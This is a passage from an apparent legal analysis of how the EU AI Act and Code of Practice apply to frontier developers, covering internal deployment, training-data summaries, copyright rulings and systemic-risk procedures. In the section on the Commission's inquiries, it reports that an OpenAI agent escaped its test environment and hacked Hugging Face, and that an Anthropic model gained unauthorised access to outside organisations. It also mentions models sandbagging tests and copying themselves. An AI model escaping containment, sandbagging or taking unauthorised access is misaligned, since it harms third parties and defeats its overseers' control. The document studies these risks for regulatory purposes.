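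However, all four routes concern AI systems, while the duties in Chapter V concern models. Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with placing them on the market. A critic could therefore accept that the Act covers an internal coding assistant but still argue that the duties for its underlying model begin at public release.

Pistillo's main reply relies on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. To be useful inside a company, a model usually needs an interface, tools and access to code or computers, which make it part of a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on specialised, often weaker models but not those built on the most capable ones.

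The reply is incomplete because Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but does not account for it in his argument. The Commission's guidelines count some internal use as placing a model on the market, but they apply the same limits.

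The Commission's position is therefore narrower than Pistillo's. An unreleased model that summarises meetings for staff would probably fall outside Chapter V, while one that runs part of a paid service would come under it. A model that helps to design its successor is harder to classify, because the successor will be a product but the older model's help may not be "essential" for providing it.

A company might also call such work scientific research and rely on Article 2(6). Pistillo considers this exemption narrow because it covers only models built specifically and solely for science. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the company puts the system into service or on the market.

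He borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to distinguish scientific research from product development. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development separately. By analogy, deliberately training a model with a flaw to study that flaw would be science, while finding ways to use the company's processors more efficiently would be product development.

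The analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. Some pure science is done on a huge scale, such as at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A general discovery about how models learn may also be used in the next commercial model. He thinks Article 2(8) protects only work done before deployment, and that deploying a model internally ends the protection just as a public release would.

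His memorandum is a preprint written for an academic commentary, and he describes the matter as an open question. If he is right, a European developer would be worse off than an American one in one respect, because engineers working with an unreleased model in Paris, unlike those in California, would be using it in the Union from the first day. The American company might still come under the Act if it gave staff in a European office access to the model.

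This difference would matter most for models that a company never sells in Europe. If the Californian company later released its model there, the Commission would still expect it to have assessed the risks from the start of training. Public release dates would probably not change much either. A European company in OpenAI's position with GPT-4 would have needed to do its risk assessment before its staff began using the model, instead of during the following six months. That might have delayed internal use, but the company would have finished much of the work well before the public launch.

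### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 gave the dispute practical importance. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The OpenAI case became public only days before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence".

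The companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and by October had sent both companies formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. According to Constantin, the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews covered the requests in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

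Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies at all, since both incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to either development or testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape during development meant the company had put it into service.

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays comments that an unnamed Commission official made to Euronews. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and the incident there did affect customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

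Scannell has the better argument on the wording of the Act. A model comes under Chapter V when a company supplies it, and a company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. Article 2(1)(a) does not treat harm in Europe as an alternative to supply. The Act does not exempt real-world testing, but this does not clearly help the Commission, because an accidental escape is hard to describe as a test.

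The Commission would have a stronger case if it focused on how the companies assessed their risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December in which people familiar with the matter described this approach. They said that, despite the research exemption, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

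How well this works may depend on which models the companies were testing. If a tested version came from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one model and argue that it was on the market when the incident happened. Its provider would then have had a continuing duty to assess its risks and keep it secure. If the tested model was entirely new, the Commission would have to show that these duties apply before release, which the lawyers dispute.

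As of early December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg's sources said it could do so that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it finds that either company broke the law, that company can ask the Court of Justice to decide how far the exemption extends.

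Both companies have been questioned even though they are American. A European developer whose agent escaped in the same way could expect at least the same questions, and would find it harder to argue that the incident had no connection with the EU. But even on the Commission's broad reading, the developer would not have needed permission to train or test the model.

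## Whether documentation and copyright duties could hold up a release

No authority has to approve a general-purpose model, but its provider needs four pieces of paperwork when the model reaches the European market. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, different people see each of them:

| Document | Who sees it | When it must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, if they ask | At release |
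| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | At release |
| Copyright policy | No duty to publish it | At release, but it governs choices made before training |
| Summary of training content | Everyone | At release |

### Technical documentation

The technical documentation is the longest of the four. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists its minimum contents, starting with simple facts such as the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence. The provider must then describe its training methods, the reasons for its main design choices, and the computation, time and energy that training took. It must also explain where the data came from, how it selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias.

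The provider of a model with systemic risk adds its evaluation methods and results to the documentation file and describes any adversarial testing and later fine-tuning. This file is separate from the Model Report that signatories of the Code of Practice send to the AI Office.

A frontier developer already has most of these facts, because its engineers need them to run the training. The Act allows developers to estimate energy use from the computing resources used. For example, if 10,000 chips each draw one kilowatt for 100 days, the training run uses about 24 million kilowatt-hours. The Commission can also prescribe how energy use is calculated.

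The origin of the data is harder to document. A company may train a large model on web pages it collected, datasets others compiled years earlier, licensed archives, users' conversations and text generated by another model. A team that kept poor records would have to reconstruct them, perhaps after the people who chose the data had left. Providers need to supply information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", but this flexibility is little help to a company whose model is among the largest and riskiest.

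Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle, since the authorities must keep the documentation confidential and they see it only if they request it. A company with incomplete documentation could therefore launch on schedule and run into trouble months later, when the AI Office asked for it.

### Information for companies that build on the model

Customers who build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of information, listed in *Annex XII*. It covers much of the same general description and adds practical details, such as how the model works with outside software and how much text it can take in at once. Companies already publish most of this in their developer guides, because customers need it to build on the model.

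The most sensitive items on the list are the model's architecture and number of parameters. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size at launch. Article 53 protects trade secrets in this exchange, so a company could argue that it may withhold the number, but it is unclear whether that protection covers items on the minimum list. A dispute over one figure probably would not keep a model off the market.

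### The public summary of training content

The training summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025. A company must fill in the template even if it refused to sign the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

The provider names the main public datasets it used and describes what it took from the web, licensed collections, users and other models. For web pages, it lists the top 10 per cent of domain names by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The template requires much less detail about licensed data, and the provider gives the size of the training data only in broad bands. The provider also describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

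According to *Just in time*, a note on the template by the law firm Slaughter and May, a provider must publish the summary of training content on its website and on all the model's public distribution channels by the time the model goes on the EU market. A provider that launches without a summary is breaking the law from the first day.

The difficulty is mainly legal and commercial. Competitors can use a list of domains to see where a company found its data, and publishers and authors can use it as a starting point for a lawsuit. A company that had used pirated books would have to choose between admitting it, publishing a misleading summary and publishing none. It might well prefer to skip the European market, in which case the summary requirement would have deterred a release. But the obstacle would be how the company had obtained its data, and a company that had obtained its data lawfully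 would have much less to fear from the requirement.

### The exemption for open licences

The provider of an open model is exempt from the two documentation duties only if it lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and publishes the parameters along with information about the model's architecture and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that excludes companies with more than a certain number of users does not qualify, even if anyone can download the model.

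The exemption exists because people who can download and inspect a model already know much of what the documents would contain. But they cannot tell from the parameters which books or websites the company used, so the copyright policy and the training summary are still required.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption because openness does not make a dangerous capability safer. Outsiders can study the published parameters, but these don't show how the developer tested the model or what it found. Under Recital 104, an open licence is therefore not enough to excuse such a model from the rules. A European company that publishes its models' parameters must produce two more documents once a model crosses the 10^25 threshold, a small burden compared with the risk assessment that begins at the same point.

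### What companies have actually published

Developers disclosed little before the Act. In June 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, by Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, scored ten developers' models against twelve requirements from the European Parliament's draft. BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, scored highest, with 36 points out of 48. Aleph Alpha's Luminous received 5. The final rules are different, so these scores don't measure compliance with the Act as adopted, but copyright was already among the weakest areas.

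The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and several major developers initially ignored it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, Google released Gemini 3 in November and Mistral released its third generation of models in December. None came with a meaningful summary, according to *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), a commentary by the digital-policy think tank Open Future. OpenAI and Google included only very brief descriptions of their data in the models' documentation.

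In these launches, a missing summary did not block the release, whether the developer was American or French. But the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, so the launches are not evidence of how companies would behave if they risked a penalty.

The number of summaries rose quickly as that date approached. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a peer-reviewed study, found only five to assess by January 2026. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article by the same researchers in Tech Policy Press, said that open-source developers were leading the way. In July, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark from Meta, which had refused to sign the Code. The list also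 included Poland's Bielik and Switzerland's Apertus, both from much smaller developers.

*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, is by the same researchers as the peer-reviewed study. It assessed 39 summaries and listed 20 as missing when the enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic and Mistral, both absent from Maynard's July count, had published summaries by then. xAI, also absent in July, has since published its first, for Grok 4.5.

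Most of the large companies could evidently complete the template and had put it off. Small teams in Poland and Switzerland completed it before some of the world's richest AI companies did, so the template is unlikely to delay a well-organised developer by more than a few weeks.

The Dublin researchers found the summaries "VERY difficult to find" and came across some almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. The researchers give each summary two grades in their running tracker, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*. A DeepSeek model received a D+ on both, and Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F.

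Even a complete summary may reveal little. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard notes that xAI reported all six types of data source and the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. The bands are so broad that very different models often fall into the same one.

The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", so a provider could face action later if the Commission decides that it isn't. But the provider can correct the summary, the technical documentation and the information for customers while the model stays on sale.

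### Why the copyright policy is harder to fix

A company cannot always fix a copyright problem after releasing a model. Training requires copying works, which authors and publishers can normally forbid under EU law. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns and other information. The exception covers only works the developer can lawfully access, and rightholders can opt out by reserving their rights.

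The copyright policy must commit the provider to identifying these opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology and respecting them. A lawyer could write the policy in a few days, but the provider has to follow it as soon as it starts collecting data.

Suppose a European developer collects a billion web pages, trains on them for three months, and discovers just before launch that its software missed the opt-outs on a tenth of them. Deleting those pages would not fix the problem, because the model has already learned from them. The developer could retrain the model, buy licences from the publishers, or launch anyway and risk being sued. Retraining might delay the release by months, far longer than any of the required paperwork would.

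Developers can easily miss an opt-out because publishers express them in several ways. Many use robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone, while others rely on a sentence in their terms of use. In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) argues that opt-outs work only if they follow a clear, machine-readable standard. But he considers the European system balanced, since developers do not need a licence for every work they use. Meta, which would benefit from avoiding such licences, funded his study.

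The AI Office is unlikely to hold up a model over individual copyrighted works. Under Recital 108 of the Act, it should check whether a provider has met its duties without examining the training data work by work. A company that has a serious copyright policy but missed some opt-outs therefore faces less risk from the Office than from rightholders, who can sue in national courts.

### Training inside and outside the EU

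The Act's drafters tried to stop companies from escaping copyright rules by training abroad. Under Recital 106, a provider that sells a model in the Union should have a copyright policy that meets European standards wherever the copying took place. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) interprets the duty the same way. On this reading, a Californian company has to respect a French newspaper's opt-out even if it copies the newspaper's articles in Virginia.

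This is hard to reconcile with copyright law, which is territorial. A country's copyright law governs copying within that country, so European law does not normally cover copying in Virginia. The legal scholar João Pedro Quintais examines the conflict in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025). He thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

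A provider that trained its model abroad could argue that its policy only has to ensure compliance with European copyright law where that law applies, and that a recital cannot extend the law's reach. The Commission could reply that Article 53 specifically requires providers to respect opt-outs and does not limit this duty to copying in Europe. This reply is fairly strong because, on this reading, the recital only clarifies what the article already permits.

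But even if the Commission is right, the American company has broken only the AI Act. The French newspaper could complain to the AI Office, but it would struggle to sue in Paris over copies that the company made in Virginia. If a French developer made the same copies in France, the newspaper could sue it for infringement, seeking damages and a court order against further copying.

In this respect, a European frontier company would be worse off than an American one, but the disadvantage comes from copyright law and would exist without the AI Act. The company could reduce it by both copying the training data and training the model in a data centre outside the Union. It would still need a copyright policy to sell the model in Europe, but European rightholders would find it harder to sue over the training.

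### The Munich ruling against OpenAI

Training abroad gives less protection if the finished model contains copies of protected works. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI on this ground in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers. The case concerned nine German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

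GEMA had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics, sometimes word for word, when users simply asked for them. The case therefore turned on memorisation, which happens when a model retains parts of its training data so closely that a user can get them back out. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains how the court reached its decision:

1. The court compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics and concluded that the model had memorised them. It did not need to know exactly what OpenAI had trained on.
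2. It treated the memorised lyrics as copies fixed in the model's parameters. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, but the court did not accept this.
3. It held that the exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes when it assembles the training data, but not the copies that training leaves in the model.
4. It held OpenAI liable for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, because users had obtained them with simple requests and had not provoked them.

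The third step poses the greatest legal risk to developers. If the exception does not cover memorised works, a company can respect every opt-out and still infringe copyright. It would need a licence for any work its model had memorised, but it usually cannot know in advance which works those will be.

The court ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the order also forbids the company from storing the lyrics on any infrastructure in Germany. This could be harder than keeping them out of ChatGPT's answers, because a filter can block the answers but leaves the lyrics in the model's parameters. OpenAI would have to remove them through further training or run the model on computers outside Germany.

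A developer that publishes a model's parameters has neither option once people have downloaded them. Under the court's reasoning, everyone who installed the model on a German server would be making another copy of the lyrics. If GEMA or a book publisher won a similar order for a whole catalogue, the developer might have to withdraw the model from Germany or pay for a licence. Payment seems more likely, since GEMA has said in a related case against the music generator Suno that it wants licence fees.

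For now, the ruling is a limited threat. It covers nine songs, and an appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The ruling also shows that a company cannot avoid European copyright claims by training in the United States, because OpenAI lost over the copies in its model and in ChatGPT's answers.

### Like Company v Google

The Munich court declined to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, partly because it considered the law clear. It also noted that a Hungarian case already before the Court of Justice would settle how to interpret the exception. In that case, Like Company, which runs several news websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions.

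The company's main example is an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary included the exact dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, took a much more favourable view of training than the Munich judges had. He thinks the exception for text and data mining generally allows companies to train language models on copyrighted works, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

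Szpunar attaches two conditions, which Cornelißen (2026) describes in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The developer must have lawful access, so it cannot take material from pirate sites or get around technical barriers such as paywalls. It must also respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, and thinks that even a sentence in a website's terms of use could be enough if current software can reliably interpret it. He suggests that rightholders use the AI Act's training summary to check whether developers have respected their opt-outs.

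A European company that met these conditions could train its models in Europe without negotiating with every publisher. The second condition may still be hard to meet, because the company's software would have to recognise opt-outs written in ordinary language across millions of websites.

Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that look up news articles while answering a question. Their providers may infringe publishers' rights if the chatbot gets past a paywall, or if its answer copies an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. These rules could lead a company to limit or switch off web search in Europe, but it could still release the model itself. They would apply equally to Google and a European rival.

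The judges may not rule on training. Szpunar advised them to reject the questions about it as hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He addressed them only for completeness, and warned in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) that he would sometimes give only "a provisional view" on such matters. His opinion does not bind the court, which heard the case in March 2026 and was still deliberating in early December.

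If the judges follow his advice and leave the training questions unanswered, the Munich appeal could become the next important test. Until a higher court decides, a company that trains in Europe can lower its risk by avoiding pirated material and respecting opt-outs, but a German court could still hold it liable for whatever its model has memorised.

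## When the systemic-risk rules forbid a release

Even a company that has finished all its paperwork may have to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns that duty into a detailed procedure. Under Measure 4.2, a company that has signed the Code may not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

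### From the notification to the Framework

The Act requires a company to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A signatory then has four weeks to confirm its Framework, which means getting every approval that its internal rules require, and must do so at least two weeks before it launches the model. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

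In the Framework, the company explains how much risk it will accept and why, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It estimates when it will have a model in a higher risk category than any it has built. It also says whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, can influence the decision to go ahead.

The company must also put particular people in charge of the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the process, and checking that it works. One arrangement that satisfies the Code includes a board committee for oversight and a senior executive who monitors risk without also running research or product development. A small company can give the oversight role to a single board member. A start-up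 could make these appointments in the months it spends training the model.

During training, the company runs quick, often automated tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as each time the total computation used doubles. If the results are worrying, it must test more thoroughly or begin the full assessment early.

### Finding and measuring the risks

The company must complete a full assessment at least once before launch. Every signatory examines the four default risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and looks for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, for example a criminal group with modest skills using the model to break into hospital computers.

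Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, expects these scenarios to matter a great deal. He founded SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management and rates companies' safety policies. He says almost no company except Meta had publicly described its scenarios, which made it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's danger thresholds made sense.

The company then tests the model. Its testers must be at least as good at bringing out the model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. If criminals could retrain the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers should do so too. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

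Finally, the company estimates how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough, but the company can also give a range. Campos gives the example of a 1 to 10 per cent chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. According to AI Frontiers, companies had typically compared test results with a capability threshold without estimating the risk itself.

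### Risk tiers and the safety margin

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its findings with the criteria in its Framework. For the four default risks, these must include tiers that are measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose a company measures cyber risk with 100 simulated attacks and has set these tiers:

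| Tier | Successful attacks | What the company has promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 19 | Release with ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | 20 to 49 | Release, but block requests for help with attacks |
| 3 | 50 to 79 | Release only to vetted security firms |
| 4 | 80 or more | No release until it has better safeguards |

The model succeeds in 44 attacks, which would put it in tier 2. But the company must add a safety margin for abilities its testers may have missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users may get around. A margin of ten attacks raises the count to 54 and moves the model to tier 3, so only vetted security firms can use it. With a margin of five, it stays in tier 2 and the company can release it to the public. The Code requires a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no figure.

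A company may release a model that reaches a high tier as long as its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

### What Measure 4.2 forbids

Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce them before going ahead. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it or withdraw it from sale, as necessary, and then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

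This prohibits release, but only until the company has solved the problem. A company that runs the model on its own computers can usually do that by having the model refuse dangerous requests, adding filters, or giving access only to vetted users. The rules would block a model permanently only if the danger were so serious that none of these measures was enough.

A company that wants to publish its model's parameters has fewer options. Safeguards must withstand deliberate attacks, including further training by users, and suit how the company distributes the model. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing and can run it without the filter. The company could remove dangerous material from the training data, but if it found the problem after training, it might have to train the model again. Otherwise it would have to keep the parameters private, at least at first. Measure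 4.2 is therefore much more likely to prevent an open release than to keep a model off the market altogether.

The measure could also interrupt training, since it covers development as well as sale. If a test halfway through showed that thieves could do great harm with the unfinished model, the company would have to improve its security before continuing. At an assumed price of €2 an hour per chip, leaving 10,000 chips idle during the pause would cost €480,000 a day.

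As of August 2025, Anthropic's safety policy let the company use temporary safeguards instead of stopping if a model reached a danger threshold before the long-term safeguards were ready. Campos thinks Measure 4.2 forbids this, which is probably too strict a reading. The measure's test is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a temporary safeguard that worked would be enough. But a company could not use a weak one just to keep to its launch date.

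### Who decides what is acceptable

The company sets the tiers, chooses the margin and makes the final judgement. The AI Office might not receive the Model Report until launch day. A careless company could set its highest tier so high that its models would always pass.

Companies in other dangerous industries have less freedom to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures at less than one per billion flight hours, according to AI Frontiers. The Code has no comparable figure for AI. Experts don't yet know how to calculate one for most of the risks, and a limit set without that knowledge could have blocked harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

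Companies must set their criteria in advance, but a signatory can update its Framework. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore overstates the protection when it concludes that companies cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release. According to Campos, Anthropic stopped counting insider threats under one of its security standards ten days before it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos suspects that it had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

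Under the Code, Anthropic would have had to explain such a change and send the new version of its Framework to the AI Office within five business days, perhaps only three days before launch. It is unclear whether the two-week minimum before launch also applies to an updated Framework. If it does, companies would have to postpone the release to make such a late change.

Another possible loophole is the "marginal-risk" clause in some frameworks, which lets a company accept more risk than it otherwise would if competitors are already deploying potentially unsafe models. The reasoning is that another dangerous model adds little risk if people can already use one. A late European entrant could make this argument about almost any model. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office told signatories that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's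 *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

The companies' discretion also makes their results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test for biological risks. An official comparing two Model Reports might not be able to tell which model was more dangerous.

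Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, that companies decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. This is only partly true for signatories. In the Model Report, they must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and explain how they decided to proceed. They must also keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. The public, however, sees at most a summary.

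As a further check, the Commission could tell a signatory that its tiers were too lax, even if the company had applied them exactly as written. According to the Code's introduction, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. CSET and AI Frontiers both wrote in early commentary that it brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would assume a signatory was complying. But the Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Union has endorsed.

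Measure 4.2 sets a strict procedure but leaves companies room to decide how much risk is acceptable. It would stop a release if the company took its own criteria seriously and found that it could not meet them. A company determined to launch could write criteria that its model would pass, though the AI Office could challenge them.

### A calendar for a first-time developer

Suppose a European start-up that has signed the Code is about to train its first frontier model. The training run will take 12 weeks, and the company hopes to launch in week 24:

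| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company finalises its training plan and sees that it will exceed 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | Last date for notifying the Commission; main training run begins |
| 6 | Last date for confirming the Framework |
| 7 | Last date for sending the Framework to the AI Office |
| 6 to 10 | Public call for outside evaluators |
| 2 to 14 | Main training run, with quick tests along the way |
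| 14 to 18 | Fine-tuning and work on safeguards |
| 18 to 22 | Full tests by the company and outside evaluators |
| 23 | The company decides whether the risks are acceptable |
| 24 | Launch; Model Report due |
| 27 | Last date for the Model Report if the company qualifies for extra time |

The only fixed waiting period before a first release is the two weeks between confirming the Framework and launching the model. It makes no difference here, because the four-week deadline falls 18 weeks before launch. It would matter to a company that wanted to launch within days of discovering that it had crossed the threshold, perhaps because it had generated more synthetic data than planned.

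The Model Report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the results. The company must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for going ahead would no longer hold. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail where their size and capacity require it.

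A company can deliver the report up to 15 business days after launch if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. It must provide an interim report without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any important changes in the wider risks. The extra time is only for writing, since the company must have finished the risk assessment before launch.

Most of this work happens during training and doesn't delay the release, but the testing might. Suppose the start-up would otherwise have tested for two weeks and launched a week later, in week 21. The Code would then have delayed the launch by three weeks, two for the longer tests and one for the formal decision and the report. The start-up could shorten the delay by designing and debugging its tests on unfinished versions of the model, because the 20 business days include that preparation.

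### What could cause a longer delay

**Outside evaluators.** Appendix 3.5 requires both the company's staff and independent experts to test the model. The independent experts need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models, and proper information security. They must not depend on the company financially, and the company must give them enough access and time. If they test at the same time as the company's staff, they add little or no delay.

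Few people may have these qualifications, and several developers may want them at the same time. A company can go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. A small company can also ask the AI Office for help. A shortage of evaluators therefore cannot block a release by itself, though the added uncertainty could push a borderline model into a higher tier.

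The evaluators cannot veto a release. If they found a serious danger and the company disagreed, the company would have to explain in the Model Report how their findings had influenced its decision and include any available report from them, subject to confidentiality. A launch against their advice would be hard to defend later.

The company must protect its model against theft by several kinds of outside attacker and by its own employees, and must guard against the model copying itself elsewhere. The Code describes one such outside attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The measures include encrypting the model's parameters, keeping a list of every device that stores them, checking employees' backgrounds and hiring people to attempt break-ins.

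Campos called this "a very big endeavor" and doubted in August 2025 that companies would be ready by mid-2026. If the start-up needed nine months and began when training did, it would finish around week 41, 17 weeks after its planned launch. It could shorten the delay by strengthening its security in stages as the model became more capable, which the Code allows. It could also replace most of the listed measures with others that served the same purpose.

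The security commitment has two exceptions that matter for European companies. It does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download, so a start-up slightly behind the best downloadable models would avoid what may be the most expensive part of the Code. The commitment also ends once a company publishes its model's parameters, so a company that publishes them soon after training is bound only briefly.

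Suppose the start-up decides in week 23 that the biological risks are unacceptable. It spends three weeks building better filters and two weeks repeating the biological tests, then launches in week 29, five weeks late. It does not have to repeat the other tests if their results are still valid. It could instead launch in week 24 with nearly all biology questions blocked and relax the restriction later. If it had to train a new model to fix the problem, it might lose several months.

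### Frequent releases

Frontier companies often release several models a year and change existing ones between releases. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that could materially undermine its safety case, such as by giving it powerful new tools, the company must finish a new assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the new version. It must also normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

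The Code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model can serve as the comparison if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or if it has passed a full assessment and the AI Office has its Model Report. The company must know the earlier model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. Second, it scores no higher than the earlier model on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company knows of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

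A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators or a public summary of its Model Report. Campos gives the example of Anthropic's Claude family, in which Opus is larger than Sonnet and Haiku. If Anthropic showed that Opus was safe and gave Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it would have little extra work to do on them.

The exception is less useful for a new flagship model, which a company normally releases because it is more capable than the last one. But the exception applies to each risk separately, so a model that was much better at programming but no better at biology might need new outside tests for cyber risk only. A company that released a much stronger model every month would still have a version in full testing almost all the time, because a month has only about 21 working days.

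Established companies benefit more than newcomers because a newcomer has no earlier model of its own to use as a comparison. It could use another company's model only if it had all the information needed to assess that model fully, including the parameters. A competitor is unlikely to share this, and even a downloadable model may come with too little information about how its developer trained it.

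### Companies that did not sign

A company that refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's own duties for models with systemic risk. But it does not have to meet the Code's deadlines, write a Framework in the Code's format or follow Measure 4.2.

Article 55 does not expressly forbid a company to release a model with unacceptable risks. The Commission would have to argue that by releasing it, the company had failed in its duty to mitigate those risks. This argument would be strong if the company had ignored a well-known safeguard, but weaker if it had done everything it reasonably could and released the model despite the remaining risks.

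In practice, a company that stays out of the Code may face a similar standard with less certainty about how to meet it. GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses other ways of complying. A Commission spokesperson called complying by other means "much less straightforward", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

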